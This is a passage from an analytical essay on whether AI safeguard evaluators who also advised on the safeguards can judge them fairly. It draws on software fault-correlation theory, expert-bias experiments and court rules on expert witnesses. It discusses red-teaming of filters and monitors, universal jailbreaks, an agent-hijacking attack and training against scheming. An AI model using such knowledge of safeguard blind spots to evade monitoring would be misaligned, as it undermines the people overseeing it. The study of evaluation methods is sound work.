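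Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is too much to hope for. For each input they considered what proportion of all the programmers who might do the job would get it wrong. This proportion measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on an input is the square of its difficulty, and averaging over all inputs gives

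chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In any realistic case, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens even if the programmers never meet or copy from one another, because an input that one program fails on is probably a hard one.

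Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers worked in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods and so to find different things difficult. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied the same reasoning to the search for faults in a single program, which is closer to safeguard testing. Each team has a miss rate for each flaw, meaning the chance that it fails to find that flaw. For a flaw picked at random,

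chance that both miss it = (average miss rate of team A × average miss rate of team B) + covariance of the two miss rates.

The covariance is positive if the flaws that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two teams each miss 20% of flaws on average. If their miss rates are uncorrelated, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both always miss the same fifth of the flaws, the chance is 20%, and the second team has added nothing. The covariance is then 0.16, four times the product of the averages. The covariance can also be negative, as it is when the two teams never miss the same flaw and so together catch them all.

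Repeating a test with the same methods is the Eckhardt-Lee case. In the 20-flaw example, the tester misses eight flaws every time and the other 12 half the time, so the average miss rate is 70%. Someone who treated five rounds as independent would expect 0.7⁵ of the 20 flaws, or about 3.4, to survive, but the true average is 8.4.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the effect with an experiment on railway signalling software, in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Of the students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 ran tests. One fault escaped only 15% of the readers but 94% of the testers. From the miss rates for that fault's program, the researchers calculated that two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%, and one round of each would leave 17.9%. The last figure is lower than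 the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently, because the faults that were hard for readers tended to be easy for testers. In the other program, faults that were hard for readers tended slightly to be hard for testers too, but one round of each would still leave the fewest undetected.

The two rounds of reading in that calculation represent two people working separately. Replacing a tester with someone who uses the same method therefore gives only the weaker result. The improvement came from changing the method, so a developer may gain less from a second evaluator who trained in the same place and uses the same tools than from one who works differently.

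Designers and testers each have a chance to catch a flaw in a safeguard. A biologist who advises on a filter and later tests it is likely to overlook the same topics both times. The dual role therefore raises the covariance between what the design misses and what the test misses, even if it leaves the biologist's average skill as a tester unchanged or improves it.

OpenAI already applies this reasoning to the safeguards themselves. For GPT-5.6, it trained the model's refusals separately from its filters to "decorrelate" them, so that an attack that beats one layer is less likely to beat the next. Separate training can't remove every shared cause of failure. In ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had used one taxonomy of biological threats both to train the model and to build the monitors, so both could have missed a danger that the taxonomy left out.

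### Programmers who never compared notes

The best-known experiment on this question found that people who worked separately made some of the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases.

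Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

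The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of them appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so contact between the students was unlikely to explain them. Experience did not prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

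Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They said that writing several versions could still be useful, but that the gain might be smaller than the theory predicted. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many of the shared failures.

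An experiment on students writing short programs doesn't show how large the effect is for experts attacking an AI filter, but it does change the baseline for judging an evaluator with a dual role. An outsider who never advised the developer will still share some of the designers' blind spots, because some mistakes come naturally to anyone who tackles the problem. Helping with the design adds to that overlap.

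### Estimating how many flaws are left

Two teams can do more than find flaws. If both test the same version of a safeguard, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of how many flaws it has, in the way that biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The formula is

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ flaws that both found.

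If the second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, it presumably found about half of all the flaws, so the total should be about twice the number it found. Subtracting the flaws that at least one team found from that total gives an estimate of how many remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose each of two teams finds six of the 20 flaws in the earlier example. If their methods are unrelated, they will share 1.8 finds on average, and 6 × 6 ÷ 1.8 gives the correct total of 20. If both can reach only the same 12 flaws, they will typically share three finds, and the estimate falls to 6 × 6 ÷ 3, or 12. Together they have found nine, so three flaws appear to be left when there are really 11. The error comes from the covariance described earlier, because teams that think alike find the same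 flaws and so both look more thorough than they are.

Repairing flaws between tests rules out even this imperfect estimate, because the second team can't find a flaw that the developer has already fixed. Both teams would have to attack the same version before any patching began, without sharing their findings. Developers have good reasons to test differently. For one of its GPT-5 campaigns, OpenAI hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology and gave them a shared channel to discuss and build on each other's discoveries. That probably produced more jailbreaks, but it also invalidated any estimate based on how often different people found the same one.

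Other testers besides the institute also looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent's safeguards. Sixteen experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the defence but not all. OpenAI didn't report how many flaws more than one group had found, so outsiders can't attempt the calculation.

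### What the cycle does well

Repairing flaws is still worthwhile. In the 20-flaw example, five rounds remove nearly 12 of them, and an attacker who thinks like the tester would find almost nothing left. If most attackers rely on well-known tricks, those 12 may account for most of the danger, though Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be very good at finding minor faults and still do little for reliability. Repairs can also fix serious flaws quickly. CAISI found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

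The institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 also seems to have helped. It met OpenAI about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August, and wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In the institute's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. An outsider would have found the same methods harder to use, because the institute could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts.

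Rising effort is better evidence than a count of patches, because it gives some idea of how hard the next flaw will be to find. But it shows only how hard that is for one group of testers. In the 20-flaw example, the tester has to work harder and harder for each new find while eight flaws remain untouched. A clean final round supports the claim that the known attacks no longer work, and that this tester, with these methods and this much time, didn't find another that does. It isn't an independent measurement of the finished safeguard.

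A tester's forecast can add a lot to what readers learn from test results, as it did for GPT-5.6. Four private firms attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reported that it had mitigated everything they found before launch. It reported the same for the specific jailbreaks found by the institute, which had discovered universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. But OpenAI also reported that the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Someone who read only about the private firms would have thought the safeguards were much stronger.

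## How having helped affects an evaluator's judgement

An evaluator who finds a flaw in a safeguard has to decide how serious it is and how to describe it. Suppose a biologist advises on a filter and later tests it, and the filter lets through an answer with three of the five steps of a dangerous procedure. The biologist could call this a failure or a near miss, and a marking scheme won't always determine which is right. Having advised on the filter gives the biologist a reason to call it a near miss.

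### Where earlier help can bend a verdict

Evaluators use judgement when they choose tests, decide how long to keep trying, score results and write conclusions. Attachment to their own advice would mostly affect the choice of tests and the scoring. Suppose a biologist recommended a way of handling questions that a user splits over several messages, believes it works, and so spends the testing time on other attacks. If a split question does get through, the biologist may treat it as an unlucky exception when an outside evaluator would count it as a failure of the safeguard. This can happen even if nobody else knows who gave the advice.

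Helping to build a safeguard puts an evaluator's reputation at stake only if others know about the help. If the developer has publicly credited the evaluator, as Anthropic credited the National Nuclear Security Administration, a failure embarrasses them both. The evaluator might then stop searching for flaws sooner, or describe a flaw as a remaining limitation. But reputation can also make an evaluator stricter. An institute known for breaking safeguards looks worse if someone else finds a jailbreak it missed than if it finds fault with a filter it helped to improve.

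An evaluator's loyalty to the people they worked with probably affects how they score and word the results more than which attacks they choose. After talking to the engineers every day for months, an evaluator may accept their explanation of a bad result too readily, or tell them about a flaw privately and leave it out of the report.

The hope of more work from the developer mainly affects how evaluators word their conclusions, since those are the part that the developer and its customers read. It doesn't always lead evaluators to praise the safeguards, because an adviser who finds nothing to improve has little to offer next time.

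Only attachment and reputation concern the earlier advice itself. Loyalty and hope of further work come from the relationship the advice created, and could arise without any advice. Most experiments mix several of these influences, so they show that a connection to one side can bias judgement, but not which part of the connection is responsible.

### Forensic experts with the same files

Psychologists and psychiatrists advise American courts on how likely a sex offender is to offend again. In some states, their advice can help decide whether someone who has served a sentence stays confined. Lawyers look for experts likely to support their side, so disagreement between the two sides' experts in real cases could simply reflect whom the lawyers picked.

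Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by assigning each expert to a side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, they offered experienced practitioners two days of free training in return for later scoring some offenders' files. The practitioners were paid $400 for the scoring and thought it was a real consultation. Some believed they were working for a public defender and others for a prosecution unit. Each met someone posing as a lawyer for that side, who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work.

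All 108 experts scored the same offenders on two standard instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups scored alike.

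The difference was much larger on the more subjective instrument, a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies on clinical judgement. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Those who did may not have known it. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that participants still didn't see the bias in their own work after the researchers sent them their scores for comparison.

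The experts in this experiment had never advised on the offenders they scored, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. The experiment therefore shows how loyalty, hope of work and a slanted briefing together affected the scores, but it doesn't test the effect of reviewing one's own work.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and asked how credible the accusation was. They told some participants that the defence had hired them, others that lawyers supporting the prosecution had, and the rest that the court had. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the accusation than those on the prosecution's side did.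 Using a structured method to compare rival explanations did not significantly change this difference in weighting.

Otzipka and Volbert recruited fewer than the 206 participants they had hoped for, so they could have missed a small effect on the ratings. They also report that other researchers had earlier tried to induce the bias with letters from the two sides and failed. The effect evidently depends on the task and on how strongly the experts identify with a side. The shift in emphasis matters to readers of safety reports, because an evaluator could score a safeguard fairly and still write mostly about the attacks it stopped.

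### Stated views and private beliefs

If a biased evaluator privately knows the truth, rewarding accuracy should lead them to report it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company, each with an agent. Everyone received the same information. The agents first gave reports to help the buyer and seller negotiate, and then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see.

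Moore and colleagues asked the agents to be as impartial as they could in their private valuations of the company. An agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. On average, the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents seem to have believed their slanted valuations, or at least could not remove the slant when they were rewarded for accuracy. They had some idea that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

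Some of the agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win future business from the client. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a further experiment, all the agents received a fixed fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their clients while others never met them. The two sides' private valuations again diverged, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and meeting the client had no significant effect.

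Money and friendship may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of side and treatment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of conversation are also a poor substitute for months of working together.

The hope of future business did change what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents hoping for more business endorsed their client's valuation without reservation, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of those hoping for more business suggested changes instead, and two-thirds of these changes would have made the valuation more extreme in the client's favour. An evaluator could likewise send a developer many criticisms and still be partial to the developer.

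Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five difficult accounting cases and decided whether to approve what the company had done. Those told that the company had hired them approved 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that an outside investor had hired them. The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary, only a line of text said who it was, and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias.

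Moore and colleagues suggest that people more easily recall arguments they have made for one side, and that they adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already said. Both could affect the biologist, who in June would still remember the arguments for the list of topics recommended in March. In this respect, the valuation experiments are closer to the dual role than the forensic experiment is, because the agents had taken a position before they had to judge impartially. However, they took it as advocates for one side, whereas the biologist was trying to get the filter right, so the effect may be weaker for the biologist.

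*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowing it. An evaluator's sincere feeling of impartiality is therefore not good evidence that they are impartial.

### Auditors who judged their own advice

Two experiments came closer to testing self-review, but their results conflict. Both involved internal auditors, who work for a company and check its controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. They may also advise on those controls.

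Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar (2018), in *Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments*, asked internal auditors to judge a flaw in a company's controls. Auditors in the position of having advised the company were less likely than the others to call the flaw a "material weakness", the most serious category, but only when the flaw was directly related to their advice.

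The auditors judged only the related flaw more leniently, which suggests that their earlier advice itself affected their judgement. Loyalty to the company or hope of more work would probably have made them more lenient about unrelated flaws too. But the samples were fairly small, and a somewhat high share of participants failed checks on whether they had taken in their assigned situation. The experiment also didn't test whether the auditors would have looked for the flaw, because someone had already identified it.

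Church and Schneider had earlier found no such effect in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*. Auditors who had helped design a control system remained objective about it, although Church and Schneider had expected that they might be reluctant to find fault with it. With one small experiment on each side, it isn't clear how common or strong the effect is.

Some evidence also comes from research in which people study how well tests they designed work. In 83 studies of nine common tools for predicting violence, the tools did about twice as well on a standard measure of accuracy when one of their English-language designers was among a study's authors. Bias is one possible reason, but designers may also train people to use the tool properly, choose the kinds of offenders it suits, or leave disappointing results unpublished.

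### Consulting fees and company accounts

Accounting firms have often sold consulting to the companies they audit. Rules introduced in 2000 made American companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, which let researchers look for an effect of the consulting on real audits. They couldn't observe the auditors' judgement directly, so they looked for signs of it in the companies' accounts.

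Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for signs that managers were adjusting the accounts to improve reported profits. One sign was profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Another was large discretionary accruals, which are adjustments to the timing of income and costs over which managers have a good deal of choice. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less.

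Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these findings. The results changed when they adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, and they found no significant link between auditors' fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts. They concluded that the earlier results depended on research design choices, and that there was no systematic evidence of auditors giving up their independence for consulting fees.

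Both studies were mainly about money. David Larcker, who worked on a later study of fees and audits, told Knowledge at Wharton that earlier research had focused on the share of an auditor's income from non-audit work. That share could show whether auditors were lenient to keep profitable clients, but not whether they were checking their own work, because an auditor might earn a large fee for something unrelated to the accounts or a small fee for designing the system that produced them.

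Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, separated auditors' fees by type of service. Using fees from 1995 to 2000, they compared companies that had restated their accounts (corrected figures already published) with similar companies that had not. Neither fees for designing and installing financial information systems nor fees for internal audit work had a statistically significant positive link with restatements. Fees for unspecified services had some positive link, and companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had fewer restatements.

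The result for system design is the field evidence most relevant to self-review, because an auditor who designs an accounting system must later rely on it or find fault with it. The United States banned such work in 2002 on the view that it does serious harm, and this result counts against that view. But a company restates its accounts only after someone discovers an error. If an auditor overlooks a flaw in a system it designed, the error may stay hidden, and the company will look just like one whose accounts were correct.

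In later research, Beardsley and Imdieke, quoted in the Mendoza College of Business' *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services*, reported that audit quality fell when about a quarter of an office's fees from audit clients came from other services. This finding is about whole offices, so the decline could have happened because consulting distracted the office from auditing, even if none of its auditors ever judged their own advice.

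### What advisers learn by helping

Defenders of the dual role argue that an adviser knows the system better and so finds more problems. Accountants call this knowledge spillover. The tax result in Kinney and colleagues' study supports this argument. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, which the researchers consider consistent with a net benefit. However, those companies may also have differed in other ways.

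More evidence comes from the large accounting firms' purchases of consulting businesses since the late 2000s. Audit quality in local offices, judged by restatements, rose after the firm bought a business whose work was related to auditing and fell after it bought one whose work was not. This supports the view that related expertise improves audits, but an auditor could use such expertise without having advised the client it audits.

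Anthropic gave its government testers design details and a list of known weaknesses, but a developer could give the same information to an evaluator who had never advised it. An adviser may also know things that no document records, such as which options the designers rejected and which parts they were never happy with, and this knowledge is most useful when there is little time to test.

Knowing the system helps an evaluator choose attacks, but Gramling and colleagues found a possible bias in how auditors rated a flaw they already knew about. An evaluator who advised on the safeguards could therefore be better than a newcomer at finding flaws but worse at judging how serious they are. Evidence that such evaluators find more flaws does not show that they score and report them accurately.

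### From clinicians and accountants to AI evaluators

The experiments apply most directly where AI evaluators have similar discretion. A fixed marking scheme leaves little room for bias when a tester scores whether an attack got past the filter on all eight questions. The bias should be more of a problem when an evaluator judges whether a partial answer is dangerous, or whether a developer's whole argument for safety is convincing, because those judgements are more like filling in the psychopathy checklist.

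In another respect, evaluators may have more room for bias than the participants in these experiments did. Murrie and colleagues gave every expert the same files, and Gramling and colleagues told the auditors what the flaw was. Red-teamers usually choose their own attacks and decide when to stop. A slight reluctance to find fault could affect both choices without being detectable in the scores.

There are also reasons to expect less bias in the developer's favour. Forensic experts work for a side that wants a particular answer, and auditors' clients want approval, but red-teamers are asked to break the safeguard and may be rewarded for doing so. This could bias them towards finding flaws. The risk of leniency is probably greater when the developer asks for an overall verdict on the safeguard rather than attacks.

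Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that bias can influence what evaluators notice and how they present it. They cite research on human experts, especially in forensic science, rather than measurements of people who evaluate AI, so this research does not establish how large the effect is in AI evaluation.

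Individual cases can't measure how much having helped affects an evaluator's judgement. Apollo Research wrote a severe report on Astra after working with OpenAI on training against scheming. This shows that an evaluator can help a developer and still be strict, but not whether Apollo would have been stricter if it hadn't helped. Similarly, *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that field studies of court experts can show a pattern of partiality in real cases but not its cause.

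A controlled comparison of scoring would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same attack transcripts to evaluators who had advised on a safeguard and to equally skilled evaluators who hadn't, then compare how many each group classed as serious failures. To separate the effect of reviewing one's own work from that of general loyalty, they could include transcripts from parts of the safeguard that the advisers hadn't advised on. Measuring bias in the search for flaws would be harder, because both groups would have to attack the same version from scratch, and the advisers would start with more knowledge of it.

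## Expert witnesses with earlier ties to the case

Judges and juries need experts for questions they can't answer alone, and some experts already have a connection to the case. They may have treated one of the parties, advised a party's lawyers, or trained the defendant. A judge can't measure how much such a connection has influenced an expert's opinion. Courts and professional bodies therefore have rules on which opinions these experts may give, what they must disclose, and how much their evidence should count.

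### Therapists who testify about their patients

Suppose a woman starts psychotherapy after a car accident and then sues the other driver. Her lawyer asks the therapist to tell the court how badly the accident harmed her. *On Wearing Two Hats* (Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky, 1997) advises therapists to refuse such requests whenever possible, even though the therapist already knows the patient well and a stranger would charge to hear her painful story again.

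Treating a patient and examining her for a court require opposite attitudes to what she says. A therapist may provisionally believe even an implausible story to understand how the patient sees her life, while an expert examining her for the court should doubt even a plausible one and check it against medical and employment records and interviews with relatives and colleagues. A therapist who investigated patients like that would lose their trust, but one who doesn't may fail to notice that a patient is faking symptoms to win a lawsuit. The therapist may also be confident that the patient has post-traumatic stress disorder without knowing whether the accident caused it, which the court has to decide.

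A therapist who testifies as an expert about their own patient has conflicting duties, because a therapist works for the patient and an expert witness has to answer the court's question honestly even if the answer ruins the patient's case. A therapist who testifies that the patient needs years of treatment may also have a financial interest in saying so, since they may be paid to provide it. When therapists give an opinion on how well the patient is recovering, they are also partly judging their own work.

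Serving as both therapist and expert witness can harm the treatment as well as the testimony. Patients who expect their therapist to testify have a reason to withhold information, and the testimony itself may hurt them. Similarly, an AI developer might tell an adviser less about a safeguard's weak points if it expected the adviser to publish an evaluation later.

Greenberg and Shuman (1997), in *Irreconcilable Conflict Between Therapeutic and Forensic Roles*, list ten differences between the jobs of a therapist and a court's expert. One is competence, since a therapist needs to know how to treat a disorder, whereas a court's expert needs to know the legal standard and how to test whether someone meets it. Even an entirely fair therapist's opinion on a legal question may therefore be unreliable, because the therapist hasn't done the work needed to support it.

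Many specialists in the field didn't see a problem. In a 1989 survey that Strasburger and colleagues cite, members of two professional bodies rated the double role the least significant of 28 possible ethical problems. In one of those bodies, 14.5% of members thought it was an ethical problem and 71% did not. In a survey two years later, forensic psychiatrists gave the least support, among 12 proposed guidelines, to one that would have extended the warning to former patients. The researchers who ran it thought many psychiatrists saw the double role as sometimes necessary and appropriate.

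Some psychiatrists also objected to Strasburger and colleagues' article. In the letter *Psychotherapist Versus Expert Witness*, a critic proposed that clinicians explain the foreseeable conflicts to the patient and address them through discussion and informed consent. That might keep the patient from feeling betrayed, but the patient's consent doesn't make the testimony more accurate.

Professional bodies now discourage the double role but don't forbid it. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law says treating psychiatrists should generally avoid acting as expert witnesses for their patients. It has held this position since at least the 1990s, and the 2005 version of its *Ethics Guidelines* is still current.

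The American Psychology-Law Society's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology*, which run until the end of 2026, cover doing both jobs, whether at once or one after the other. The society encourages a psychologist asked to do both to disclose the risk and try to refer the work to someone else. If that isn't possible, the psychologist can consider leaving a long gap between the jobs, asking the judge for directions, or consulting colleagues. Strasburger and colleagues likewise accept that a small town may have only one qualified practitioner.

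### Facts that only the treating doctor has

A court that barred treating doctors from testifying would lose a lot of evidence. A contributor to MDedge's *Examine evidence expert witness testimony* asked whether an outsider's opinion, formed in an hour or two, should count for more than that of the psychiatrist who has treated the patient for years. The treating doctor may also have known the patient before anyone thought of suing, and a later examination can't recover those earlier observations.

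The usual compromise is for the treating doctor to testify as a fact witness, someone who reports what they saw and did. Strasburger and colleagues recommend a version in which the therapist can describe how the patient behaved in treatment and report the diagnosis and prognosis made at the time, but should not comment on other witnesses' reports or on whether the accident caused the illness. Better still, the therapist can offer the treatment records instead of testifying. If a lawyer presses for more, the therapist can answer that treating someone gives no objective basis for an opinion on a legal question.

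The line is hard to draw because a diagnosis is itself an opinion. The American Psychology-Law Society treats testimony about a patient's diagnosis, progress and prognosis as an ordinary part of clinical work, but it excludes opinions on legal questions such as criminal responsibility or fitness to stand trial. In *Westerhof v Gee Estate* (2015), Ontario's Court of Appeal let certain treating practitioners give opinions on a party's medical condition without the formal report that other experts must provide, as Mondaq's *Guiding the gatekeeper* explains.

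A judge can also trust a witness fully on facts but less on opinion. The Academy of Experts' *British Nuclear Group Sellafield Ltd v Gemeinschaftskernkraftwerk Grohnde GmbH & Anor* describes a dispute between nuclear companies in which one side's employee gave both kinds of evidence. The judge placed "complete reliance" on him for the facts but thought his job put him at an "inevitable disadvantage" as an expert.

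### Consulting experts and testifying experts

In American civil cases, lawyers can hire a testifying expert or a consulting expert, who only helps them prepare. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what each side must show the other in federal courts, treats the two experts' papers very differently.

The other side can obtain a consulting expert's findings and opinions only in exceptional circumstances, for example if the consultant tested a piece of metal that no longer exists. This rule lets lawyers ask someone how weak their case is without their opponents learning the answer.

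A testifying expert usually has to write a report for the other side before the trial. It must contain every opinion the expert will offer, the reasons for it, and the facts or data the expert considered, along with the expert's qualifications, pay and recent testimony in other cases. Since 2010 the rule requiring the report has protected drafts and most of the expert's communications with the lawyers, but not facts or assumptions that the lawyers supplied and the expert used.

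Suppose an engineer privately advises a builder's lawyers in spring that a beam was probably too thin, and in autumn agrees to testify about why the building collapsed. The rule doesn't forbid this, but the spring notes may lose their protection from disclosure. Judges generally protect only papers that the engineer wrote or read purely as a consultant. The notes on the beam concern the subject of the testimony, so the other side will probably get them and can ask the engineer about any change of view. A memo on how to question the other side's accountant could stay private. In *B.C.F. Oil Refining v. Consolidated Edison* (1997), a federal court in New York held that doubtful cases should go in favour of disclosure.

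Careful lawyers therefore often hire two experts, a consultant who hears their worries about the case and a witness, and call only the second to testify. The witness then has no private advice to defend, but the court may never learn that the consultant thought the case was weak. The rule is mainly meant to protect each side's preparation, and any gain in the witness's independence is a side effect.

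### Excluding evidence or giving it less weight

A judge who learns of a tie can refuse to hear the expert or give the evidence less weight. In *Liverpool Roman Catholic Archdiocesan Trustees v Goldberg (No 2)* (2001), an English court excluded the expert's evidence. A Catholic diocese had sued a barrister over his tax advice, and he wanted another tax barrister to testify for him. The two had been friends for many years and belonged to the same chambers, a group of barristers who share offices.

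Two judges considered the diocese's objection. In March 2001 Mr Justice Neuberger left the decision on whether to exclude the friend to the trial judge. According to Law Gazette's *Expert evidence*, he held that a close relationship doesn't make someone incapable of giving independent evidence, and that the diocese had confused a lack of independence with things that might cause it.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Evans-Lombe, was stricter. He thought a court should exclude an expert if a reasonable observer might think the relationship could make the expert unduly favourable to one party, "however unbiased" the expert's conclusions probably were. The friend had written in his report that he didn't believe the relationship would affect his evidence, but that his sympathies were more engaged than an expert's normally would be. According to the Law Gazette, the judge found his evidence unacceptable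 because of this admission. Under a rule like this, an expert can be worse off for being candid, since a friend who had kept quiet about his sympathies would have given the judge less reason to exclude him.

In 2002 the Court of Appeal disapproved of the strict test in *Factortame (No 8)*. According to isurv's *R v Secretary of State for Transport ex parte Factortame*, the court held that experts should ideally have no interest in the outcome, but that having one does not automatically make their evidence inadmissible. Experts should disclose any interest to the court as soon as possible, so that a judge can decide whether to let them testify.

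In *Toth v Jarman* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered an expert's undisclosed tie. A father had sued a doctor over the death of his five-year-old son, who had a rare disease and needed an injection of glucose in an emergency. The trial judge found that the doctor had negligently failed to give it, but that the boy would have died anyway, so the father lost. On appeal, the father argued that one expert had an undisclosed conflict of interest because the expert belonged to a committee of the Medical Defence Union, which was defending the doctor.

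According to Thompsons' *Withdrawal of admission subject to restrictions*, the court held that a conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The key question is whether the expert's opinion is independent, though a court will probably decline to act on evidence from someone with a material or significant conflict. A party should disclose a possible conflict when it first gives the other side the expert's report, or as soon as practicable if the conflict arises later.

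In *Toth*, the court thought the father should have known about the committee. But it found the expert's link to the committee immaterial, because members stepped aside from discussions of any case in which they were experts, and the expert was not serving on the committee at the time of the case.

Experts may have to disclose a tie even if they don't think it creates a conflict of interest. In the England and Wales High Court's *Rowley v Dunlop & Anor* (2014), an accountant declared in his report that he knew of no conflict of interest. His senior partner was a director of a finance company that would receive a large share of any money the claim brought in. The judge saw no evidence that either accountant would profit from the result, and refused to exclude the report because of the connection. But he criticised the accountant for not mentioning it. The two partners had discussed whether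 there was a conflict, which in the judge's view showed there was something the other side needed to know.

The judge in *Rowley* also said that courts rarely admit evidence from an expert with a financial interest in the outcome. If the expert owes a conflicting duty to someone else, he said, whether the evidence is admitted depends on the circumstances, while a personal or other connection with a party normally affects only the weight of the evidence. He didn't mention earlier advice on the thing in dispute, though he was describing only the most obvious ties.

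The Supreme Court of Canada's *WBLI v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), usually known as *White Burgess*, came closer to self-review. Shareholders had hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton for various tasks, and its work convinced them that their company's former auditors had made mistakes. They sued the auditors and asked Susan MacMillan, a partner in a different Grant Thornton office, to review the evidence. She concluded that the auditors had not met their professional obligations. The auditors objected that her firm could be liable if the court rejected its approach, and that she could be personally liable as a partner.

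The first judge excluded MacMillan's evidence, reasoning that an expert must both be independent and appear so. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that it doesn't matter whether a reasonable observer would doubt their independence. Judges should exclude experts for failing this requirement only in very clear cases. They can consider lesser doubts when they weigh the benefits of hearing the evidence against the risks. The court found nothing in the record to show that MacMillan couldn't be fair, so it allowed her evidence.

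The Supreme Court described the "acid test" of impartiality as whether the expert's opinion would stay the same regardless of which side had hired them. The test detects loyalty to a client well, but it is less effective at detecting problems with self-review. An expert who had earlier advised on a design might defend it whichever side was paying, and would pass the test despite being biased. An expert who overlooked the same flaw both when advising on the design and when reviewing it would also pass.

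Courts even hear opinions from people whose own work is in dispute. According to the Academy of Experts, the English Court of Appeal decided in *DN v Greenwich* (2004) that professionals accused of negligence may give evidence on why their conduct met the expected standard. Their evidence may be less objective than an independent expert's, which can make it less convincing but does not make it inadmissible. In a 1991 case, the same court held that an architect who was suing for his fees could give an opinion on the value of his work. These witnesses are reviewing their own work, but this does limited harm because everyone in the courtroom knows it.

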